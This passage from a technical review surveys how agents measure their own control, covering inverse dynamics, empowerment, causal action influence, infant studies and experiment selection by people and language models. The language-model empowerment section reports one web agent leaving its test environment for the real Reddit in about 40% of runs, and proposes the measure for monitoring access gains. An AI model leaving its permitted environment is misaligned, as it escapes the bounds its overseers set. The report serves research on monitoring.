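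Efroni and colleagues point out that a model that looks only one step ahead can ignore too much. Suppose a robot on a ring of positions 0 to 5 can step left, step right or stay, and the positions are labelled 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2. A step right always raises the label by one (with 2 going to 0), a step left lowers it by one (with 0 going to 2), and staying leaves it unchanged. The change in label therefore identifies every action, even though opposite positions on the ring share a label.

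*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) trains a model to predict the first action from observations further apart, which encourages it to distinguish positions that share a label. If the robot starts at 0 and has label 2 after two steps, it may be at position 2, having stepped right twice, or at position 5, having stepped left once and stayed once. The model can predict the first action better if it distinguishes these two positions.

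The gap between observations may have to be long. In an example from *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024), an agent has a choice in only one of four states, between a loop that returns after two steps and a loop that returns after three. Every state can be reached from any other within three steps, but a model trained on gaps of up to three steps can succeed without distinguishing two of the states, because the first time both are possible is four steps after the choice. If the greatest distance between states is D, gaps of up to 2D² + D steps are enough unless the system is periodic, meaning that it returns to its states only at multiples of some fixed interval longer than one step. For a periodic system, there may be no gap long enough. Levine, Stone and Zhang solve this by also requiring the learned state and the action to predict the next learned state.

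*Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (2024), by the same three researchers, removes the need to restart the environment. It proves that an agent can, with high probability, recover its controllable states from one unbroken run. The agent must know upper limits on the number of those states, the distance between them, and the time it takes for the part of the environment it can't control to become nearly independent of its earlier state. The result covers a finite number of controllable states that respond deterministically to actions, so it suits a maze better than a robot arm.

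Current work uses inverse dynamics to train models that predict from images. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) trained a network on pictures of two dots, one that followed the agent's commands and one that moved at random. The learned representation had two significant dimensions, which matched the two coordinates of the controlled dot, and left out the other dot. The method does not distinguish actions that produce the same visible change. It can also keep a variable the agent doesn't control if a biased policy makes that variable correlate with the agent's actions.

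*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) divides the representation into two parts. Training requires the action to be predictable from one part and penalises the other part if the action can be predicted from it too. On a block-pushing task with 64 moving rectangles around the edge of the image, CF-JEPA succeeded in 57% of trials and a version of the Sensorimotor model in 27%. The division hurts performance when there is nothing to filter out. On an arm-reaching task without added distractors, CF-JEPA succeeded in 61% of trials, while a simpler model with no inverse dynamics succeeded in 86%. The method also still relies on the assumption that the uncontrollable part never affects the controllable part, which a person working next to the robot would violate.

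Liu and colleagues compared their procedure with a multistep inverse model, which did worse. In reacher_hard with 50 distractors, two of the six variables the inverse model selected were distractors, and the agent's return was 28 instead of 929. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to those two distractors, but a more likely cause is that they took the place of two real variables, since the method could select only six. An agent trained on the full observation, with all the real variables and six distractors, still scored 748.

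The inverse model in this comparison also learned only from baseline trajectories, in which the actions followed sine waves and responded to the state. If it had learned from the randomised trajectories, no confounder could have influenced the actions it was predicting. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for randomising actions but weaker evidence against inverse dynamics. An inverse model is a reasonable choice when the actions in the data were already random, or when the observations are images, because no single pixel is a meaningful variable to test.

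### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Both approaches so far decide whether a variable responds. Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, estimate how much of each change the agent caused. Their title uses a term from biology: reafference is the part of a sensation that an animal's own movement produces. They define the effect of action a, given the current observation x, as

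δ(a | x) = E[X′ | do(a), x] − E[X′ | do(∅), x]

where X′ is the next observation, E means the average, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Suppose an agent tries to move one space forward, and the space is free 70% of the time. When it is free the effect is 1, and when it is blocked the effect is 0. The average over all situations is 0.7, which is wrong in each of them, so the agent should condition on what it sees.

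A neural network learns to predict how the observation will change after each action. From the same observation, the agent uses the network to predict the change after taking the action and the change after doing nothing, then subtracts the second from the first. In Freeway, this separated the chicken's movement from the traffic. In a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, it separated the effect of pushing the cart from the effect of gravity. An earlier walking robot had learned about its own movements on flat ground, so its model of what its actions do included the effects of gravity.

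The subtraction needs an action that amounts to doing nothing, and enough examples of it for the network to learn from. Standing still is a natural choice for the chicken. For a drone in flight, cutting the power means falling, while keeping the motors steady means hovering, so the measured effect of a small turn of the controls depends on which one counts as doing nothing. The method also assumes that the agent bases its actions only on what it observes. Wilkins and Stathis tested only effects on the next observation. To measure an effect n steps later, they propose following the action with n − 1 steps of doing nothing, but leave this to future work.

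In *Dueling World Models*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for a null action by subtracting the average prediction over all available actions from the prediction for each one. Anything the model predicts identically for every action cancels exactly. They tested this by measuring how well a linear formula could recover the true positions from what remained. In Freeway, it recovered none of the traffic's movement (R² of 0) and most of the chicken's (R² of up to 0.88, where 1 is perfect). The subtraction also works on an already trained model.

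Measuring an action's effect against doing nothing gives different numbers from measuring it against the average over all actions. Suppose moving left or right heats a motor by 1 degree and staying still does not heat it. Measured against doing nothing, the effects of left, stay and right are 1, 0 and 1. Measured against the average, they are 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3. Both show that the motor's temperature responds, but only the first gives the heating that each movement causes. If the agent could only move left or right, both effects measured against the average would be 0, so the heating would not show up.

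Li and colleagues report that their method fails when distractors move with the action. Some of these distractors are confounded with the action, while others do respond to it but are of no use to the agent. Subtraction correctly keeps the second kind because they are controllable. In a simple grid world, planning with the separated predictions worked well despite many distractors, but an attempt on larger control tasks failed, apparently because the model's errors grew over several steps. If an accurate predictive model already exists, subtraction takes little extra computation to find what responds on the next step, but the result will include any confounding the model learned.

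### Responding is not the same as being useful

An agent's action can change a variable even when the agent can't choose the new value. *CIG* (2026) describes test environments in which one action fills part of the screen with new random content. The agent decides when the content changes but can't influence what appears. A test of reachability should mark this part of the screen as controllable, even though the agent can do little with it. This difference between triggering a change and choosing its result is one reason for measures such as empowerment.

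An agent may need to observe a variable that it cannot affect. A self-driving car, for example, must see traffic lights even though it cannot change them. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) describes a small version of this problem, in which one corner of an image was light or dark at random and the agent earned a reward only if its action matched the corner. After training that favoured controllable features, a simple classifier could read the corner from the agent's representation with 52% accuracy, which is close to guessing. Accuracy rose to 100% when training also included the rewards, and to 77% when it included rewards for only 2% of the steps.

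Liu and colleagues' benchmark could not reveal this weakness because none of the distractors they added was relevant to the task. In other settings, an engineer should not use a controllability mask as the only filter on a policy's inputs. A variable that fails the test should be kept if it helps predict the reward or choose the best action.

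## Measuring how much control an action gives

The tests in the previous section identify which variables respond to the agent, but not how much control they give. A car's horn and steering both respond to the driver, but the steering gives far more control. ΔP measures the strength of one action's effect on one yes-or-no outcome. An agent with many actions and possible outcomes needs a measure that covers all of them together.

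### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed such a measure in 2005 and called it empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as the capacity of a communication channel that runs from the agent's actions to what its sensors later register. In state s it is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and equals log₂ n for n equally likely results. The first term measures how varied the results are, and the second measures how uncertain they remain once the action is known. Their difference, I, is the mutual information between action and result. The maximum is over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

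When chance plays no part, an agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct results it can reach. An agent that can move north, east, south or west on an open grid can reach four distinct results, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A single wall to the north doesn't change this, because staying in place is still a distinct result. In a corner with a second wall to the west, moving north and moving west both leave the agent in place, so only three distinct results remain and empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

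An agent in the corner that chose its four moves equally often would stay in place half the time, and the mutual information would be only 1.5 bits. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best distribution, and it also works when results are random:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. For each action a, calculate d(a) = Σ P(s′ | a) log₂ [P(s′ | a) / P(s′)], which measures how far its results differ from the overall mix of results.
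3. Multiply each action's probability by 2^d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average of d(a) stops rising. That average is the empowerment.

In the corner, d is 1 for each blocked move and 2 for each open one. One round changes the probabilities from 1/4 each to 1/6 for each blocked move and 1/3 for each open one. All three results are then equally likely, and the average reaches 1.58 bits.

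Random variation in outcomes does not raise empowerment. If the floor is so slippery that every move ends on a random neighbouring square, both entropy terms are 2 bits and empowerment is 0. Empowerment also gives weak effects less weight than ΔP does. A button that makes a lamp light with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1 has a ΔP of 0.8 and an empowerment of 0.53 bits. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, ΔP halves to 0.4, but empowerment falls to 0.12 bits.

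Many studies leave out the maximum and measure the information under the agent's own policy, which *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls on-policy empowerment. This can differ greatly from the maximum. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, borrow Polani's example of a footballer who could send the ball in many directions but, in front of an open goal, will only shoot. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state has an on-policy empowerment of 0 there, even if many actions are available and the chosen one is excellent.

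Empowerment can also cover sequences of n actions. Salge and colleagues report values for a 10-by-10 maze in which an agent can move in four directions or stand still. Five steps allow 3,125 sequences, and empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits depending on the starting square, or 11 to 46 reachable squares. With one step, a tiny room can score as highly as an open field, while with a hundred steps all positions score the same because the agent can reach every square from every other.

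Empowerment measures causal influence only if its probabilities describe the effects of interventions. Salge and colleagues therefore use P(S′ | do(a)), the probability of S′ when action a is set by intervention. They accept observational data only if they can rule out confounding and reverse influence.

### Control in a particular situation

The clinic from the first section shows how much the score depends on what the agent can see. Without the patients' ages, the agent chooses between cure rates of 30% and 40%, and its empowerment over recovery is about 0.008 bits. If it can see ages, it has 1 bit of control over patients aged 0.3 to 0.4, because the treatment determines whether they recover, and none over the rest, for an average of 0.1 bits. In the second clinic, where the treatments cure different people, the choice determines the outcome for everyone younger than 0.7, and the average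 is 0.7 bits. The coin-toss trials give the same results in both clinics, so an agent that cannot see ages would calculate 0.008 bits in each.

Wilson and colleagues use a small maze in which one arm, chosen at random, holds cheese and the other holds a shock. An agent that enters an arm cannot leave. A cue at a third location shows which arm holds the cheese. Before visiting the cue, the agent expects the same chance of cheese or shock from either arm, so the two arms count as one option. This gives it two distinguishable options in total, or 1 bit of empowerment. After seeing the cue, it can tell the arms apart, so it has three options and 1.58 bits. Inside an arm it has 0 bits, because every action has the same result.

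These figures are calculated from the agent's beliefs about what its actions do, and Wilson and colleagues made those beliefs accurate. If the beliefs were wrong, the calculation would give only the control the agent believes it has.

A robot arm's control over an object also changes from moment to moment, since the arm can move the object only when it is close enough to touch it. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with a quantity they called causal action influence:

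C_j(s) = I(S′_j; A | S = s)

Here S′_j is the next state of one object. A neural network learns to predict the object's next position from the current state and an action. The method draws 64 actions uniformly at random, predicts the result of each, and averages how much each prediction differs from the mixture of all 64. When the agent is far from the object, the predictions are nearly identical and the score is close to 0, but they diverge as it gets near. Because the actions are drawn uniformly, the score is a lower bound on one-step empowerment, just as 1.5 bits was below the empowerment of 1.58 bits in the corner.

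In a simulated task where an arm picks up an object, the score separated moments of control from other moments with an AUC of 0.97. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen moment of control scores higher than a randomly chosen moment without it, so guessing would give 0.5. A contact sensor reached 0.79. One likely reason is that the arm also has control just before contact, if one of its available movements would reach the object. Because control depends on which movements are available, the score describes a situation and cannot assign credit to a single action. An arm next to the object still counts as being in control even if it moves away.

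The score also worked as a reward. With no other reward, the simulated arm learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. When Seitzer and colleagues added the score to the task's own reward, the arm reached a 60% success rate four times faster. The method requires a world already divided into objects, and it measures influence only one step ahead. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state, which rules out hidden confounders.

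### The infant and the mobile

*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes a classic test of how people first discover that they control something. Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a crib mobile to an infant's foot, so that kicking moved the mobile. Infants as young as three months learned to move it. In related experiments, infants smiled and cooed when their actions consistently produced an effect, but not when the same effect happened independently of them. A 2023 study found that infants alternate between kicking and lying still. Lying still gives them less movement to watch, but it shows them what the mobile does when they don't kick.

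Xu and Triesch (2025), in *From Kicking to Causality*, built a simulated version. Their agent has the body of an 18-month-old, lies on its back and sees the mobile through one eye. At each step of 600 milliseconds, it decides for each of 12 limb joints whether to apply full force, in a random direction, or none. The agent's reward is the Causal Action Influence Score (CAIS):

CAIS(a) = W₁(p(h | a), p(h))

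Here h is what the agent sees next, p(h | a) is the distribution of h after action a, and p(h) is the distribution of h averaged over all the agent's actions. W₁ is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. When h is a single number, W₁ is the average gap between matching quantiles of the two distributions. The agent learns 49 quantiles of each. Unlike mutual information, W₁ grows with the size of the change, so a kick that moves the mobile further scores higher.

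In the experiment, the mobile hung free for the first 500 steps, an invisible rope connected it to one limb for the next 1,500, and the rope was gone for the last 500. Xu and Triesch compared CAIS with two simpler rewards: the distance the mobile travelled and how much the agent's visual representation changed. With each of the three rewards, the agent learned to move the attached limb.

They then repeated the experiment with a random 40-newton force pushing the mobile throughout. Both simpler rewards were now high and erratic in every phase, and only the agents with CAIS learned to move the limb tied to the mobile. When Xu and Triesch added a reward for surprise to CAIS, the agent briefly moved that limb more after the rope disappeared. Psychologists call this an extinction burst and see it in people and animals when a familiar reward stops.

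The experiment shows that comparing distributions can find a weak signal in heavy noise, which is useful. It doesn't establish Xu and Triesch's conclusion that CAIS succeeds because it infers causes, while the simpler rewards detect only correlations. The paper calls the random force a confounder, but the force pushes the mobile regardless of what the agent does, so it is noise. Averaging over more steps might also have made the simpler rewards work.

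CAIS is itself a measure of association. It equals causal influence only if the agent chooses its actions independently of the outcome's other causes. Suppose the mobile is not attached to the infant, but a parent is there on half of the steps and moves it 4 centimetres on each of them. The infant kicks on 90% of steps when the parent is there and on 10% otherwise. The mobile then moves after 90% of kicks but on only 50% of all steps, so kicking has a CAIS of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 centimetres even though it has no effect on the mobile. If the infant kicked equally often whether or not the parent was there, the mobile would move after 50% of kicks and the CAIS would be 0.

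The simulation has a milder version of this problem, because the agent bases its actions partly on what it sees the mobile doing. A mobile that is already swinging can influence the next action and will also tend to keep swinging, but neither distribution in the formula is conditioned on the current state.

Another difficulty is that the baseline p(h) includes the effects of the action being tested. If every kick moves the mobile 4 centimetres and the infant kicks half the time, kicking scores 2. If the infant kicks 90% of the time, kicking scores only 0.4, and if it always kicks, kicking scores 0, although each kick still moves the mobile just as far.

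Comparing each action with doing nothing from the same observation, as Wilkins and Stathis do, would solve both problems. They subtract averages, but a distance between distributions also detects effects that don't change the average. A kick that moves the mobile 4 centimetres left or right with equal probability has an average effect of 0, but its Wasserstein distance from doing nothing is 4 centimetres.

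### How children and adults judge control

Yiu and colleagues asked whether people look for control, for variety, or for the combination of the two that gives high empowerment. They showed three machines to 120 adults and 80 children aged five to ten. Each machine had three slots and turned one star into another. In one machine, the size of the slot determined the size of the new star. Another produced stars of the same size from every slot, and the third produced stars of random sizes.

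The researchers then added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked for an extra-small star. The right choice was the new slot on the machine where slot size mattered, and 46% of children and 81% of adults chose it. The researchers set chance at 33%. When participants had to make hats of different sizes, children chose a suitable slot 56% of the time and adults 87%.

Finally, participants chose one machine to keep, either for work ("to make new things") or for play. Some of the shares below are calculated from the paper's test statistics. The text gives the share of adults who chose the random machine for work as 66.7%, but the statistics imply 6.7%.

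| Machine | Children, work | Adults, work | Children, play | Adults, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot determines size | 49% | 75% | 31% | 59% |
| Always the same size | 31% | 18% | 34% | 21% |
| Random size | 20% | 7% | 35% | 20% |

Both groups noticed the difference between control and variety, and both cared about it more for work than for play. This is weaker evidence that people seek empowerment for its own sake, because anyone who has to make things of particular sizes needs the first machine, whatever their motives, and children no longer preferred it when they were choosing a toy.

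The study's labels also differ from the formal measure. Yiu and colleagues describe the second machine as purely controllable, but choosing among its slots gives 0 bits, the same as for the random machine. The second machine's user controls only whether the star is transformed. If leaving the star alone counts as an action, a machine that always turns medium stars into large ones gives 1 bit, and the random machine gives about 0.47 bits because a third of its stars come out the same size they went in.

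### Empowerment of language-model agents

A language-model agent that browses websites has too many possible actions and pages to count. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate its empowerment from records of what it did. For each step, they pick a later observation at random, with nearer ones more likely. They train two neural networks to recognise this observation among decoys. One is given only the current observation, and the other is also given the action. The average difference between their scores estimates how much information the action carries about the future. This is on-policy empowerment, which is measured for the agent's actual behaviour and not maximised over all possible ways of choosing actions.

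Song and colleagues first tested their estimates of empowerment in two text games where they could calculate it directly. The estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values. They then tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of imitation websites with tasks to complete. On three of the four sites, empowerment rose with task reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, and Song and colleagues suggest that the agents could already navigate it well but were held back by their reasoning about prices. Across all 16 pairs of model and site, the correlation between empowerment and reward was only 0.39, but simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, had correlations of 0.16 or below.

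Two failures explain part of the gap between empowerment and success. On the imitation Reddit site, one model left the test environment in about 40% of its runs, often for the real Reddit, which raised its empowerment score but didn't help with the tasks. In a customer-service test with retail tasks, the smaller models invented invalid commands and received varied error messages. Because their actions determined what they saw next, they scored higher on empowerment than a larger model, though all the models failed nearly every task.

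The agent's goal can also confound the estimate. An on-policy measure needs the agent to act differently in the same state, and here it does so partly because its goal varies between runs. The goal influences the current action and every later one, but the estimator does not receive it as a separate input. Suppose an agent clicks on a broken link labelled "printers". The click does nothing, but it shows that the agent wants a printer and will therefore probably be looking at printers later. Unless the current observation already reveals the goal, the estimate treats this information as an effect of the click. Adding the goal to the inputs of both networks would remove this source of confounding.

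Song and colleagues suggest using the measure to detect when an agent gains access to something. In one test, the agent had to find a username and password before it could use a shop's administration pages. Typing valid credentials scored higher, as it should, averaging 0.27 bits compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. But true mutual information cannot be negative, so the estimator is off by at least 0.09 bits in places, and a monitor should not rely on differences smaller than that.

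### What a single score hides

Two machines from Yiu and colleagues' second study would have the same empowerment, log₂ 3 bits. In one, the slot determined a star's size and its brightness was random. In the other, the slot determined brightness and size was random. Asked which machine they would keep to make things bigger, 73% of 66 children and 80% of 60 adults chose the one that controlled size. Empowerment could not have guided that choice, because it doesn't identify which variable the slot controls.

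The total also depends on which variables it covers. In a grid world described by Salge and colleagues, an agent can push a box. Empowerment is higher near the box if the agent's sensors register it and the same everywhere if they don't, even though the agent's ability to move the box is identical in both cases. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this choice in the formula as a matrix that selects which parts of the state count.

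Adding variables to what an agent observes can make its empowerment score useless. Wilson and colleagues found that a standard version of their maze also reports the agent's position, so every action has a distinct result, empowerment is at its maximum from the first step, and the cue no longer affects it. The same happens when an agent observes a log of its own actions, because each sequence of actions produces a different log even if nothing else in the world responds.

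Bits measure how many distinguishable results an agent can produce, regardless of how useful those results are. Song and colleagues note that one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. Wilson and colleagues propose calculating empowerment only over the observations that the agent has preferences about. This would have excluded the agent's position from the maze calculation, but it would also hide side effects. For example, a robot that has preferences only about a cup would get no score for its ability to knock over the vase next to it.

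The score is more informative when calculated separately for each variable that passed the earlier tests, at several horizons, with a record of the actions and baseline used. The table can then give the variables that matter to the task their own column and still include the vase.

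## Choosing which action to try next

The tests described so far use actions drawn at random or taken from a fixed set. An agent that can run only a few tests has to choose them more carefully. A common rule is to pick the test the agent expects to remove the most uncertainty about how the world works.

### Expected information gain

The agent starts with a list of hypotheses and a probability for each. The expected information gain of a test x is

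EIG(x) = H(F) − Σ P(y | x) · H(F | x, y)

where F is the true hypothesis, H is entropy, and the sum runs over the possible results y. The first term is the agent's uncertainty now, and the second is its average uncertainty after the test. The difference is a mutual information, as in empowerment, but between the result and the hypothesis instead of the result and the action.

The formula is simpler when a test has two possible results, each hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty, and all N hypotheses are equally likely. If n of them predict "on", then p = n/N and the gain is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The gain is largest, at 1 bit, when half the hypotheses predict each result. It is 0 when the agent can already predict the result.

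### Four objects and two rules

Developmental psychologists study this kind of reasoning with the blicket detector, a machine that turns on when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) renamed the blickets "nexioms" so that participants would not rely on knowledge of earlier studies. Their task uses four objects, here called A, B, C and D. The machine follows either a disjunctive rule, where any one nexiom turns it on, or a conjunctive rule, where all the nexioms must be on it together. The 16 possible sets of nexioms and two rules give 32 hypotheses, or 5 bits of uncertainty.

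These counts assume that a machine with no nexioms never turns on. Before any tests, a given single object turns the machine on under 9 of the 32 hypotheses, so testing one object has an expected gain of 0.86 bits. The expected gain is 1.00 bits for testing two objects together (15 hypotheses), 0.93 for three (21) and 0.34 for all four (30).

Many people would still begin by testing one object at a time. Suppose the nexioms are A and B. The table shows how many hypotheses are left after each test.

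| Tests made | Disjunctive rule, one object at a time | Conjunctive rule, one object at a time | Conjunctive rule, all objects but one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 1 (A alone, or all but A) | 9 | 23 | 11 |
| 2 (B alone, or all but B) | 4 | 18 | 6 |
| 3 (C alone, or all but C) | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| 4 (D alone, or all but D) | 1 | 13 | 1 |

Four single-object tests provide all 5 bits under the disjunctive rule but only 1.3 bits under the conjunctive rule. In the conjunctive case, the machine stays off every time, and each "off" eliminates few hypotheses. Samiei and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater ambiguity of conjunctive rules. For example, if A and B turn the machine on together, either might have done so alone.

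The last column suggests instead that conjunctive rules take longer to find mainly because people start with an empty machine. Adding a nexiom to an empty machine turns it on under a disjunctive rule, just as removing a nexiom from a full machine turns it off under a conjunctive rule. Starting with a full machine is no better in general, because under a disjunctive rule with two nexioms, removing any one object leaves the machine on.

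An agent that doesn't know the rule can calculate the expected gain before each test and choose the highest, a strategy called greedy because it looks only one step ahead. With A and B as nexioms and a conjunctive rule, one greedy sequence is:

1. Test A and C. The machine stays off, which leaves 17 hypotheses.
2. Test A, B and D. It turns on, which leaves 9.
3. Test A and B. It turns on, which leaves 4.
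4. Test B. It stays off, and the only hypothesis left is that the machine needs both A and B.

A conjunctive rule is not always slower to find than a disjunctive one. If the rule had been disjunctive, a greedy agent that also started with A and C could have needed five tests (A and C together, then A, B, C and D separately).

### How people and language models choose tests

Samiei and colleagues divided 306 adults equally among three conditions. Active explorers chose their own tests. Passive observers watched an active explorer's tests and results. Passive proposers suggested tests but saw the results of an active explorer's tests instead of their own. Among the half of each group that faced a conjunctive rule, 69% of explorers, 45% of observers and 12% of proposers identified exactly the right objects, and 82%, 69% and 57%, respectively, chose the right rule.

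The comparison between explorers and observers is the more informative, because both groups saw the same evidence. It indicates that people learn more from tests they choose themselves, perhaps because those tests address the hypotheses they are considering. The proposers' poor performance is harder to interpret, because a proposer who believed that each result came from the test they had suggested had false evidence, which would mislead any learner.

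Adults averaged 9.6 tests under the conjunctive rule and 6.4 under the disjunctive one. Both averages are well above the greedy agent's four or five, but the participants did not learn until after testing that only two rules were possible. Children may not show the same difference between rules. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children averaged about 12.4 actions under either rule.

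Six language models did the same task as the active explorers. The table shows how often each identified both the objects and the rule.

| Agent | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
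| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 solved 92% of its conjunctive trials, compared with 67% for the average adult, and needed slightly fewer tests when it succeeded (10.4 against 11.2). Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models generally remain below the top human performers on conjunctive rules, but they define the top performers as participants who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. All six models now have newer successors, so the table is better evidence of how hard the two rules are than of what models can do now.

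### Disjunctive bias and confirmation bias

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that language models reliably inferred disjunctive rules but struggled with conjunctive ones, even when the evidence for both was equally good. This bias appeared across model families, sizes and prompting styles, and human adults have a similar one.

An agent's biased beliefs can also distort its choice of tests. Suppose an agent gives the disjunctive hypotheses a combined probability of 90%, divided equally among them, and the conjunctive ones 10%. Its expected gain is now 0.99 bits for testing one object and 0.89 bits for testing two. An agent that follows the formula perfectly will therefore start with single objects, even though those tests provide the least information if the rule is conjunctive.

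GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the models. They ask a model for many hypotheses, discard duplicates, and give the rest equal weight. The model then chooses actions to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible, updates the list after each result, and repeats. In a version of the task with eight objects, models that started with enough hypotheses did as well on conjunctive rules as on disjunctive ones.

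Language models do not resemble people in every way. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared more than 20 models with people on judgements about two causes of one effect. When people learn that one cause is present, they tend not to lower their estimate of the other's likelihood enough. Most of the models did not make this error.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's current guess, is a separate problem. The psychologist Peter Wason studied it in 1960 by telling people that 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, which was "any three numbers in increasing order". They could propose other triples and learn whether these fitted. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" might try 8, 10, 12, but that triple fits both rules, so the result cannot distinguish them. A better test is 3, 5, 9, which fits only the hidden rule.

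In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language-model configurations a similar game with various rules. The configurations that more often proposed triples contradicting their own guess tended to succeed more often. Two prompts designed for people helped. One asks for a triple that is the opposite of the last one in some respect, and the other asks for two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't.

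The headline rise in average success, from 42% to 56%, matches the figures for the six configurations that reason at length before answering. In the other five, average success was 19% without either prompt, 25% with the "opposites" prompt and 13% with the two-rule prompt. Success at the game also depends on more than seeking contradictions. Qwen3-32B's success rose from 33% to 41% when it switched to its reasoning mode, although it proposed far fewer contradicting triples. Proposing a triple that fits the current guess can also be a good test if the true rule may be narrower than the guess.

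Jhaveri and colleagues then fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on answers the models had given with the "opposites" prompt. Without the prompt, the fine-tuned models did better than the originals on the number game and on the blicket task, which was not part of this training. On the blicket task, fine-tuning helped less than using the prompt directly.

All these methods can fail if the truth is missing from the agent's list of hypotheses, because information gain measures only how well a test separates the hypotheses on the list. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) tested this with a detector whose rule changed partway through. Their agents used the language model Sonnet 4.5. One addition guided the agent through four stages: testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating hypotheses and verifying the answer. Another checked whether a previously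 reliable rule had stopped working and, if so, added a stage for investigating the change.

The four stages accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy, and the check kept the agent from committing to an outdated rule. Neither addition reliably helped when the order of the objects mattered or when the machine responded at random, even though the agent had checks for both possibilities.

A detector task also lets the agent see every object and every result correctly. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of interactive games that add hidden confounders, selection bias and measurement error, which real experiments often have.

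### Learning to experiment from other agents' experiments

Much of a language model's training consists of predicting text that people wrote. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) took up the open question of whether an agent can learn to experiment from such passive training. They trained an agent to imitate an expert in a world with five variables, A to E, whose causal connections changed in every episode. The expert first intervened on each variable in turn, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible.

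D never influenced E in the training episodes, even indirectly, but was E's most important influence in the test episodes. The agent had to discover this new connection through its own experiments and then use it, and it earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal ones more closely than those of simpler strategies, such as repeating whatever had given the highest value so far. In a version with ten variables, the agent also learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, including in combinations it had never seen.

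In the two-box example, the model that imitated an expert fell into self-delusion because the expert acted on information that the model never received. The expert in Lampinen and colleagues' study instead learned the connections from experiments whose results were in the training data, so an imitator that runs the same experiments gets the same kind of evidence.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. It had to find out which property of an object (colour, shape or texture) earned a reward. After four written examples involving two of the properties, it could experiment correctly when the third determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

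The study shows that an agent can passively learn a strategy for experimenting, but it still has to act to find out how a new environment works. The worlds were small and had no feedback loops. The training data contained good experiments to imitate, and an agent would not learn the same strategy from records in which nobody experiments.

### How many experiments a causal graph requires

The detector has one effect and a short list of possible causes, but in a larger system any variable might influence any other. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) calculated how many experiments are needed to find every direct causal connection among N variables. An experiment here means randomising a chosen set of variables and collecting enough data, possibly from thousands of trials, to know exactly which variables are independent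 of each other.

Randomising a variable shows what it influences but hides what influences it. For any two variables, there are three cases:

- If the agent randomises only one of them, it learns whether that one directly causes the other.
- If it randomises neither, it learns whether there is a direct connection but not necessarily which way it runs.
- If it randomises both, it learns nothing about the connection between them.

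In the worst case, the agent needs either the first two kinds of evidence for each pair or the first kind in both directions. This takes N − 1 experiments if the agent can randomise only one variable per experiment, and at most log₂ N + 1, rounded down, if it can randomise any number at once.

To apply the faster method to eight variables, the agent numbers them from 0 to 7 in binary (000 to 111). In the first experiment, it randomises every variable whose first digit is 1. It then does the same with the second digit in the second experiment and the third digit in the third. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, at least one experiment randomises one of them but not the other. Variable 111 is randomised every time, which hides whatever influences it, so the agent also needs a fourth dataset, collected without interventions. Changing one variable at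 a time would take seven experiments.

If the agent can randomise at most k variables at once, with k less than N/2, the number is

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) · log₂ k

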